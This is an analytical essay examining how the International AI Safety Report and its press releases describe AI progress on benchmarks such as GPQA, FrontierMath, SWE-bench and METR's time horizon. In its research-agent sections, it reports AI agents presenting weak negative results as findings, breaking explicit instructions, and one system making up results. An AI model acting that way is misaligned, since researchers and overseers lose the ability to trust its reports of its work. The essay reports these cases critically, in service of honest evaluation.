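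Some developers' claims deserve less trust. In 2025 Meta faced reports that it had inflated the results of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version that differed from the one it released. Meta denied the reports, but according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. OpenAI at least disclosed that the o3 it released differed from the one it had announced, but a reader could not have told the two cases apart from the published score alone.

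### Gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad

The First Key Update reports that several general-purpose models reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems "under competition-like conditions". The February 2026 edition identifies them as Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental, unreleased model from OpenAI. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary school students, who get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each and must write complete proofs, not just final answers.

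In an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company's model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. He also estimated, in a passage reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that top human solvers need about one minute per problem on the MATH benchmark, ten on AIME and 100 on the olympiad. By his estimates, the olympiad requires much longer chains of reasoning than the tests in Bengio's o3 note on which AI was already close to full marks.

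OpenAI had three former olympiad medallists grade each of its model's solutions, while Google DeepMind announced that the olympiad's own coordinators had graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Google's result is therefore better supported, although OpenAI's graders were qualified and mathematicians can check any proof they are given. The report's passages on the olympiad don't identify the graders of either set. The phrase "competition-like conditions" covers both grading by an outside body and grading by people the company chose, and the report could have distinguished them in one more clause.

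The description of the models also changed, from general-purpose in the First Key Update to "specialised for mathematical problem-solving" in one passage of the 2026 edition. Wei, however, had credited OpenAI's success to general-purpose methods and denied that it came from a narrow, task-specific approach. The difference affects what governments should expect next, because general methods would make similar gains in law or engineering more likely, whereas the success of a system built for mathematics would be weaker evidence about other fields. OpenAI disclosed little about its model's design and training, so outsiders couldn't settle the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that this lack of disclosure drew criticism at the time.

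Both publications credit the progress in mathematics mainly to reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. The evidence for inference-time compute is strong, because researchers can vary the compute while keeping the model fixed. ARC Prize did this with o3, and the 2026 edition's chart of a single model, s1, comes from a similar experiment.

The role of reinforcement learning in the olympiad results is less clear. Rewarding correct solutions is straightforward when a program can compare the model's answer with a known one, as it can on AIME, but a proof several pages long has no single answer to compare. Bengio mentions systems that avoid this problem by pairing a language model with a program that checks each step of a formal proof, but OpenAI's model wrote in ordinary language without tools. OpenAI must have found some way to judge such proofs in training, but it didn't publish the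 method. The report's explanation is therefore plausible for the olympiad result but incomplete. The First Key Update leaves open the separate dispute over whether any of these gains amount to genuine reasoning.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Chollet's harder version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one puzzle or gives the shapes a symbolic meaning. People with no training can still solve the puzzles within two attempts, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium, far below the 30% ceiling Chollet had given for the December version.

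However, about 16 months after the test appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026). A reader who had concluded in spring 2025 that reasoning models could not handle such puzzles would have been wrong by then. The gap between the two o3 models was real, but it delayed the trend by much less than it might have seemed at the time.

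The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. Forlini reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 63% with ARC Prize's standard harness (scaffolding) and 99.9% with a more powerful one. ARC Prize ran the tests itself, so this time a difference in testers does not explain the 37-point gap. The standard score is better for comparing models, because each gets the same support. The higher score shows what Astra can do with support that suits it. A minister given only one of the scores would be misled into thinking either that the test is still hard for AI or that AI has solved it.

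Scores on FrontierMath have changed even more. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave AI even odds of reaching 55% on the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 97.6% for Astra on Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult problems. Its table also listed GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and neither scored below 78% on that tier in any version that Forlini describes. The forecasts concern easier problems, so the figures can't be compared directly, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is very unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones. AI therefore appears to have passed the experts' 2030 estimate about four years early.

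Part of the difference may come from the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Any wrong official answers would have lowered scores on the old version. Because the test changed, o3's scores of 10% and 25% aren't directly comparable with Astra's 97.6%.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Anthropic has no such access, but its model, Fable 5.1, also did very well, so seeing the problems in advance is unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores, although it could have contributed to OpenAI's lead.

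The size of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 depends on which version of OpenAI's announcement a reader saw. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Fable 5.1's score on Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours, and then to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back, while Astra stayed at 97.6%. These changes amount to only a few problems. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count towards the usual score, so each of the remaining 41 is worth 2.4 points. All of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Fable 5.1 went from 36 to 32 to 34, and Astra had 40 throughout, so Astra's lead ranged from four problems to eight.

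OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the scaffolding and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. In another revision, which closely resembles the o3 case, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then said it was considering returning to the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thinks such late changes are normal before a launch, but he wants developers to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

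## Graduate-level and expert science questions

In May 2024, Bengio's interim report described Anthropic's Claude 3 model as approaching the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In February 2026, the press release for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) said that leading systems had "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". Scores rose steeply between those dates, but most of the evidence for the comparison with experts comes from one multiple-choice test, and answering multiple-choice questions is a very small part of the work that people with PhDs do.

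### How the claim grew

| Publication | Claim about science questions | Score given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Claude 3 approaches graduate-level experts | None |
| January 2025 | o1-preview matches experts with a PhD in the area of each question | 70% on GPQA Diamond |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Several models reach top scores on graduate-level problems | None |
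| February 2026 | Leading models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond | Over 80% on GPQA |
| Press release, February 2026 | Leading systems exceeded PhD-level experts on science benchmarks | None |

The claim about Claude 3 relies on a document from Anthropic itself. Bengio notes that the benchmark appeared after Claude 3's initial training, which makes it less likely that the model had already seen the questions. Still, "approaches" may overstate Claude 3's performance. GPT-4o, released in the same month as the interim report, scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, and Bengio's January 2025 report puts experts at about 70%. If Claude 3 did roughly as well as GPT-4o, it scored about 20 points below experts.

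The February 2026 edition describes AI performance on science benchmarks more carefully than its press release does. Bengio and colleagues write that AI has passed graduate-level performance on "some scientific benchmarks", and they name GPQA Diamond as the one where models exceed PhD-level experts. The press release omits both the word "some" and the benchmark's name. This could easily mislead readers, because a few months earlier the best models had answered only about a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, which also covers science.

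### How GPQA works

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Its designers, led by David Rein, hired specialists who had or were pursuing PhDs to write the questions. Other specialists in the same field answered each question and suggested improvements. Then skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

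The specialists got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34%. Guessing would get 25%, so searching the web helped them very little. GPQA Diamond, the subset that the International AI Safety Report uses most, consists of 198 questions chosen because specialists tended to get them right and most of the others got them wrong.

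The January 2025 International AI Safety Report gives three scores on GPQA Diamond: 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023, 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for o1-preview in September 2024. It attributes part of the rise to o1-preview's step-by-step reasoning. If the models guessed blindly among the four options whenever they couldn't work out an answer, they worked out about 11%, 32% and 60% of the answers respectively. These figures are rough because models can often rule out an option or two, but the rise over those 15 months was probably steeper than the raw scores suggest.

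### Who counts as a PhD-level expert

In these comparisons, "PhD-level" refers to specialists working alone on questions in their own field. The specialists were not the leading scientists in their fields, and some of those in GPQA's original tests hadn't finished their PhDs.

The designers of GPQA chose the questions in its Diamond subset partly because the specialists who checked them answered correctly, so a fair human baseline for the subset needs different experts. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report states in a caption that o1-preview performs on par with people who have a PhD in each question's field, but the caption doesn't give the number of people or their exact score.

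On a test of 198 questions, a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. It is therefore reasonable to describe o1-preview as "matching" the experts if they scored close to 70%. A later model that scores well over 80% very probably outperforms the average specialist on questions of this kind.

The comparison understates the models' breadth. Suppose GPQA had equal numbers of questions in its three fields, and a chemist scored 65% in chemistry but only 34% in biology and physics. The chemist would get about 44% overall, far below a model that scores 80% across all three. A university that sent each question to the right department would do much better than the chemist. The chemist's 44% is the relevant score for a government that wants to know whether AI could replace one adviser, while the specialists' scores are more relevant for one that already employs a range of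 scientists.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring close to full marks on older tests such as MMLU. They collected questions from specialists around the world and rejected any that leading models could already answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of data on AI, describes the exam as built to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. The very low early scores therefore don't mean that the models knew almost nothing about the subjects.

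In the First Key Update, Bengio reports that the best models answered about 26% of the questions correctly by August 2025, up from less than 5% for models released in early 2024. The accompanying opinion piece in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describes a rise from about 5% "at the beginning of this year" to about 25%. This is roughly the same gain in eight or nine months instead of about a year and a half, which makes progress look about twice as fast.

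Some of the official answers may be wrong. The title of a 2025 analysis by Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, states that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Bengio cites the analysis in the First Key Update among several sources on the "known shortcomings" of AI evaluations. He gives the 26% score two sentences later, but readers have to look up the reference to learn that the criticism concerns the same exam.

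The effect of such errors grows with the score. Suppose 30% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answers. A model that solves 26% of these questions would score about 18%, a loss of 8 points. One that solves 90% would score 63%, a loss of 27 points. If those subjects made up a fifth of the exam and all the other official answers were correct, a perfect model would score 94% overall. Errors on this scale can't explain why models did so badly in 2025, but they would make high scores hard to interpret.

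The capability chapters of the February 2026 edition give no score for Humanity's Last Exam. Stanford HAI reports that leading models' scores on it rose 30 percentage points in a single year. If they started near 5%, they ended near 35%, which is low enough for the exam to still distinguish between leading models. It may not do so for long, because Stanford HAI also finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months.

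GPQA Diamond has less room left to show improvement. Once a model scores above 80%, fewer than 40 of the 198 questions remain for later models to get right, and some of those may be flawed. The benchmark can still show whether a small or cheap model has caught up with the leading models of 2024. It is also useful for measuring elicitation, as in the s1 chart by Bengio and colleagues.

### From answering questions to helping with research

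Each full-length edition lists things that most experts agree AI can do. The entry on science has always concerned problems that someone else has already set, and it changed less between editions than the comparison with experts did. It covered solving "textbook" problems in May 2024, textbook problems up to graduate level in January 2025, and "well-posed, exam-style" problems at graduate level in February 2026.

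The lists of what AI cannot do changed more between editions. The interim list includes developing entirely novel complex ideas. The January 2025 list replaces that entry with multi-day research projects. The February 2026 list includes both multi-day projects and problems that need novel insight. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which suggests that the entry on novel insight may already be out of date for problems with a known answer.

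Most of the evidence on research in the First Key Update shows AI assisting researchers. The update cites a study of 153 papers on human-computer interaction whose authors reported using AI to understand earlier work, generate ideas and analyse data. Another study looked for wording characteristic of AI in 15 million biomedical abstracts and found signs of AI use in at least 13.5% of publications from 2024, and in up to 40% in some disciplines. This is good evidence that scientists use AI to write, but it doesn't show whether AI improved their research.

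AI systems did worse when they worked without people. An evaluation of one autonomous research system found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasionally made-up results. Reviewers also rated AI-generated research ideas below published human ideas. This is a demanding comparison because published ideas have already been through selection, and many other human ideas would also be rated below them. Bengio concludes that AI systems are useful research assistants "but not yet autonomous scientists".

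The report's section on biological risk describes AI's abilities quite differently. It says AI "co-scientists" can independently do work such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, which used to take teams of experts weeks or months. Its examples are a replication of research on antimicrobial resistance and the quick validation of new medical treatments. Both passages can be true, because a system may handle one stage of a project well and still fail at the whole. But the report marks the sources for these examples with an asterisk, which indicates company work, and a replication shows only that AI can reach a result people had already reached. An official who read just one of the two sections would get a misleading picture.

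The February 2026 edition has stronger cases. Bengio and colleagues cite a team that used AI agents, under high-level human guidance, to design new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and then tested them in a laboratory. These tests are more convincing than any exam score because they show whether a nanobody binds to its target. The peer-reviewed journal *Nature* published the work. Other systems found algorithms that are more efficient than long-standing human designs, although the source for that claim is again a company. Bengio and colleagues add that such advances often depend less on the newest model than on how researchers combine the model with other tools.

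### Two research projects that the agents failed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could carry out whole research projects. They gave the agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so it could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

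The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each project it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, its own computer and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without human help, and its early ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. Both papers still got clear rejections:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
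|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, decided they had failed, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also broke explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

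Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which picked out many of the faults that the human graders later found. Across dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. So the systems could often recognise bad research, which is closer to what an exam tests, but they couldn't use the criticism to produce better research.

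Six days is much less than the months the original authors had, and no human team tried the same questions under the same limits. A good doctoral student might also have failed in six days. But lack of time or money doesn't explain much of the result, because both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They have released the reviews, along with the agent's paper and logs for the project that is now public, so that other experts can judge for themselves. The study's authors include Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who were in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the report's Senior Advisers.

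Two papers are a very small sample, and another model might have done better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffolding, and found nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the study. They plan to test more papers with later models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Successes that outsiders can check

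Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers written by Sakana's AI Scientist and submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold, and a system called Zochi got a paper into a major language-technology conference with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because conference reviewing involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

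Developers can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one acceptance. An acceptance is therefore informative only if the developer also discloses the number of attempts.

The best results from 2026 that Kirgis and colleagues list come from tasks that a program can score. In one project, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, they improved methods for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than people who had worked on the problem for a limited time. The developers reported these results themselves, but outsiders can check a training speed by rerunning the code. Like GPQA, these tasks also suit AI because someone has already decided what counts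 as success, whereas the agents in the two NeurIPS projects had to decide that for themselves.

OpenAI made a broader claim in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. This is real work inside a leading laboratory, so it could matter more than any benchmark score. But Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of it in the 81-page system card, OpenAI's description of the model and its test results, so outsiders have very little to verify.

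## Programming tests and the length of tasks AI can finish

In May 2024, Bengio's interim report said general-purpose AI could write "short computer programs". In February 2026, the press release for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report said leading systems could complete some software tasks "that would take a human programmer multiple hours". Most of the numbers behind this change come from two measurements. SWE-bench Verified counts how many known faults in real software a system can repair. The time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR, estimates the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate. Both show rapid progress, but in 2026 OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench tests were faulty, and METR began to run out of tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

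### From short programs to whole repairs

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, says in its key findings that general-purpose AI "can write computer programs", no longer limiting the claim to "short" programs. It also says that new models had done markedly better on programming tests since the interim report. These statements don't specify how long or difficult the programs were.

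In the First Key Update, Bengio reports that between late 2024 and mid-2025 AI went from simple coding assistants to agents that can plan, write code, test it and fix bugs, at least in fairly simple projects under idealised conditions. An agent can correct some of its own mistakes because it can run the program, read the error message and try again, whereas an assistant suggests a few lines and leaves the programmer to test them.

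In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed writing and debugging code for "narrow, well-defined software tasks" among the things most experts agree AI can do. The limit was now how clearly someone had defined the job, rather than the length of the program, as in 2024. They also warned that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

### How SWE-bench turns a fault into a score

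Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023. Its problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. The designers looked for reported faults that a developer had fixed and added tests for. For each fault, they restored the code to its state just before the fix. The model gets this old code and the fault report, but not the developer's fix or the tests.

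Here is an invented example, much smaller than a real one. A project contains this function for calculating an average:

```
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A user reports: "If the list is empty, I get a confusing message about dividing by zero. Please tell me that the list is empty." The model has to find the function, which in a real project could be in any of hundreds of files, and change it. A program then runs two kinds of test on the changed code:

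- Some tests failed before the developer's repair and must now pass. Here, an empty list should produce a suitable error.
- Other tests passed before the repair and must still pass. Here, the average of 2 and 4 should still be 3.

The model gets one point if every test passes and none otherwise. This makes scoring easy and consistent, and the second kind of test catches repairs that break something else. But the score depends entirely on the tests. Suppose the developer's error message was "values must not be empty", and a test requires exactly those words. A model that writes "the list is empty" has done what the user asked but gets no point.

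OpenAI knew of such problems early on, and in 2024 it had software developers check a sample of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that they accepted. Bengio describes them as small to medium-sized problems. He reports in the First Key Update that the best models solved almost none of them at the beginning of 2024, about 40% in late 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025. The press release for the update, carried by PR Newswire, rounds "almost 0%" down to none and adds the later figure of over 70%.

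### What OpenAI's audit does to the trend

The second edition's main chart of capabilities includes SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026, twenty days after that edition came out, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, which supplied the SWE-bench scores for the charts in both the First Key Update and the second edition, has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since 3 September.

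The 59.4% figure refers to 82 of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, where unfair tests are most likely to be found, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower.

Unfair tests make models look worse than they are. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no model ever earned a point on the 82 flawed problems. The fair way to score the models would then be to count only the other 418:

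| Date | Best score on all 500 problems | Same result on the other 418 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of 2024 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Late 2024 | about 40% | about 48% |
| Mid-2025 | over 60% | over 72% |
| October 2025 | over 70% | over 84% |

On this assumption, the true rise was steeper than the rise in published scores. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has seen the developer's repair can reproduce it without solving the problem. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many points each model gained this way, so nobody can calculate a corrected trend from it. An audit of failures also reveals little about tests that accept wrong repairs, because models would seem to have solved those problems.

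Unfair tests, like mistakes in an answer key, matter most for high scores. If the 82 tests rejected every ordinary correct solution, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 83.6%, so a gap of a few points between two models that both score over 80% is very weak evidence that one is better at programming. A rise from near 0% to 60% is still good evidence that models became much better at fixing software, because the agents of early 2024 failed on hundreds of problems with no known flaw.

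Even if the tests were perfect, a percentage on SWE-bench wouldn't show how long the tasks take. A repair that takes an experienced programmer ten minutes counts the same as one that takes an afternoon, so an official can't tell from a score of 70% how much work AI could take over.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is an attempt to supply that scale. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which the International AI Safety Report cites for most of its figures on task length. It works in five steps:

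1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The original set has about 170 tasks in software engineering and research, from quick fixes that take minutes to new features that take days.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they needed when they succeeded. For tasks that nobody completed under these conditions, its researchers estimate the time.
3. An AI agent tries each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
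4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people.
5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The time horizon therefore refers to human working time. An AI system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or take all night. The figure also doesn't mean that the system can work unattended for two hours.

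The curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. METR plots it against the logarithm of task length. Going from five minutes to ten then counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten, which is sensible for a set of tasks that range from minutes to days. One way of writing the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

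Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *p* is the agent's chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2. Success declines gradually with task length when *b* is small, but when *b* is large the agent does well on almost all tasks shorter than its horizon and badly on almost all longer ones.

### A worked example

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success on METR's original tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to work out the whole curve of success rate against task length.

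*h* is 289 minutes. At 27 minutes *p* is 0.8, so 1 + (27/289)^*b* = 1.25 and (27/289)^*b* = 1/4. Taking logarithms gives *b* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. With this *b*, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

For a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 is about 0.60, and *p* is 1/1.60, or about 63%. The same arithmetic gives the other values in this table:

| Time the task takes people | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success | Source of the figure |
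|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | about 90% | Arithmetic |
| 27 minutes | 80% | METR |
| 1 hour | about 71% | Arithmetic |
| 2 hours | about 63% | Arithmetic |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | METR |
| 8 hours | about 43% | Arithmetic |
| 16 hours | about 33% | Arithmetic |

The curve is quite flat. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of almost five hours, but it should fail about three in ten one-hour tasks and still complete about a third of the tasks that take a person two working days. A single horizon doesn't show how quickly the success rate changes with task length.

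### Half an hour or multiple hours

Two summaries of the February 2026 edition describe task length differently. In the list of key developments near the front, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that a programmer would need about half an hour to do. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. The press release, issued the same day, refers to tasks of "multiple hours". Neither summary gives a success rate, and the key development has no reference.

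The two summaries probably differ because they use different success thresholds. In the chapter on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems reach 50% success on software tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. The next chapter gives about 30 minutes at 80%, and a technical supplement gives 2.5 hours at 50% and 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. All three cite METR for these figures. "About half an hour" fits the 80% figures and "multiple hours" fits the 50% figures, so both summaries can be correct about the same systems.

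The previous year's figure, "under 10 minutes", supports this reading. The First Key Update reports that the 50% horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, so "under 10 minutes" is too low to be a 50% horizon. It does fit the 80% horizon, which doubles about every seven months according to the 2026 edition. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes would have been 30/2^(12/7), or about nine minutes, a year earlier.

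The word "reliably" is harder to defend. An agent with an 80% success rate fails one task in five, and if a job consists of five such tasks with independent results, the agent completes all of them only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the edition that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings if nobody checks the work. The same publications also use "reliability" and "reliable" for other standards, which could leave an official unsure whether AI is reliable. The First Key Update defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that AI can complete "with 50% reliability", and the 2026 chapter on current capabilities concludes that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible".

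The word "some" also makes both summaries weaker than they sound. An agent that completes 10% of its five-hour tasks can complete "some" multi-hour tasks. One sentence with both success rates would have avoided the confusion: on METR's tasks, the best agents succeed about half the time on work that would take a person two hours or a little more, and about 80% of the time on work that would take half an hour.

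The choice of threshold also affects how much progress a reader sees. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give for earlier systems, but its 50% horizon is almost twice the 2.5 hours they report. Opus 4.5 was much better than earlier systems at long tasks but not noticeably more dependable on short ones. An official who followed only the 80% figures would therefore miss the large advance in the 50% figures.

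One figure in the technical supplement doesn't fit the rest. Bengio and colleagues write that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. A logistic curve through their own figures, with 80% success at 25 minutes, gives about 41% at four hours. A curve steep enough to fall to 25% by then would put the 80% horizon at about 83 minutes. The 25% figure might describe raw results on a handful of four-hour tasks, which needn't follow the fitted curve closely, but the supplement cites no separate source for it. Its claim that success rates "drop sharply" beyond the horizon therefore warrants caution, since the decline on METR's curves is gradual.

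### Objections to the time horizon

METR's original set contains few long tasks, so each curve depends on a small number of results at those lengths. If there were only ten tasks of around five hours, and an agent's true success rate on them was 50%, the standard error of its measured rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, an error of 16 points in either direction at that length would move the 50% horizon by a factor of about three, to roughly 1.5 or 15 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, so the shorter ones help to narrow the range, but stating a horizon to the minute still greatly overstates its precision.

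METR responded to this objection by publishing a revised set of tasks with its *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. The horizon for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, and the horizon for GPT-5 rose from a little over two hours in METR's first test to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the models themselves hadn't changed. A change of this size doesn't undermine a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but readers should check which set of tasks METR used before comparing a figure from 2025 with one from 2026.

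The second objection is that the tasks are almost all in software and related research. An agent with a two-hour horizon on these tasks may have a much shorter one in accounting or nursing, so the results don't show that AI can do two-hour tasks in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other fields. According to Bengio's summary, horizons for operating a computer by sight and for self-driving seem to grow at similar rates, but AI performs worse in both fields and the evidence is less robust. This supports the idea that task length is growing outside programming too, but it also confirms that a horizon measured in one field doesn't apply to another.

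Critics also point out that the tasks are tidier than real work. Bengio and colleagues say the tasks leave out limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. This list comes from Kwa and colleagues, so METR raised the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier ones, but had improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that progress is confined to neat problems. It is less convincing about real workplaces, because even the messier tasks had a clear goal and a way to score the result.

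Automatic scoring also leaves out part of the job. Bengio and colleagues cite another METR study, in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An agent can therefore pass METR's check without producing work an employer would consider finished. SWE-bench has the same limitation, since its tests only check whether the code behaves correctly.

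The human times are also open to question. The people who do METR's tasks are skilled but usually new to the code. Someone who has worked on a program for years might take twenty minutes to make a repair that takes a capable newcomer two hours. The horizon is therefore better for comparing AI with a new contractor than with an experienced employee. This may be one reason why experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial took 19% longer when they used AI.

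Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. Bengio writes in the First Key Update that the measure tracks the "complexity" of tasks, but a task can take hours because it is tedious rather than because it needs much thought. According to the 2026 supplement, models are very good at generating code and converting it from one form to another, but bad at deciding how to structure a program or reorganising code across many files.

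### How fast the horizon has grown

None of these objections explains the size of the increase. According to the 2026 edition, the 50% horizon was a few seconds in 2019 and about 2.5 hours in 2025. If the 2019 figure was five seconds, the horizon grew 1,800-fold. Even if the 2025 figure were three times too high, the increase would still be 600-fold.

The speed of the increase is less certain. Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months, measured over about six years. In the First Key Update, Bengio reports much faster growth, from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which is about 2.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, but METR's figures from January 2026 also show faster growth in recent years, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 compared with about 196 days since 2019. A seven-month doubling time therefore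 describes the whole period reasonably well but is probably too slow for its last two years. Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on which rate the forecaster extends.

### Where measurement stood in late 2026

METR corrected its method again in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 had already gone from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. A full 20% reduction would lower the second figure to about 4 hours 16 minutes, below both earlier estimates.

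Newer models are harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can estimate a 50% horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve doesn't cross 50% within the range of the data, so the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. METR can then state only a lower limit with confidence.

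In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of a single estimate, and cautioned that its figures were not robust. Quoting only one of the three gives a false impression of precision.

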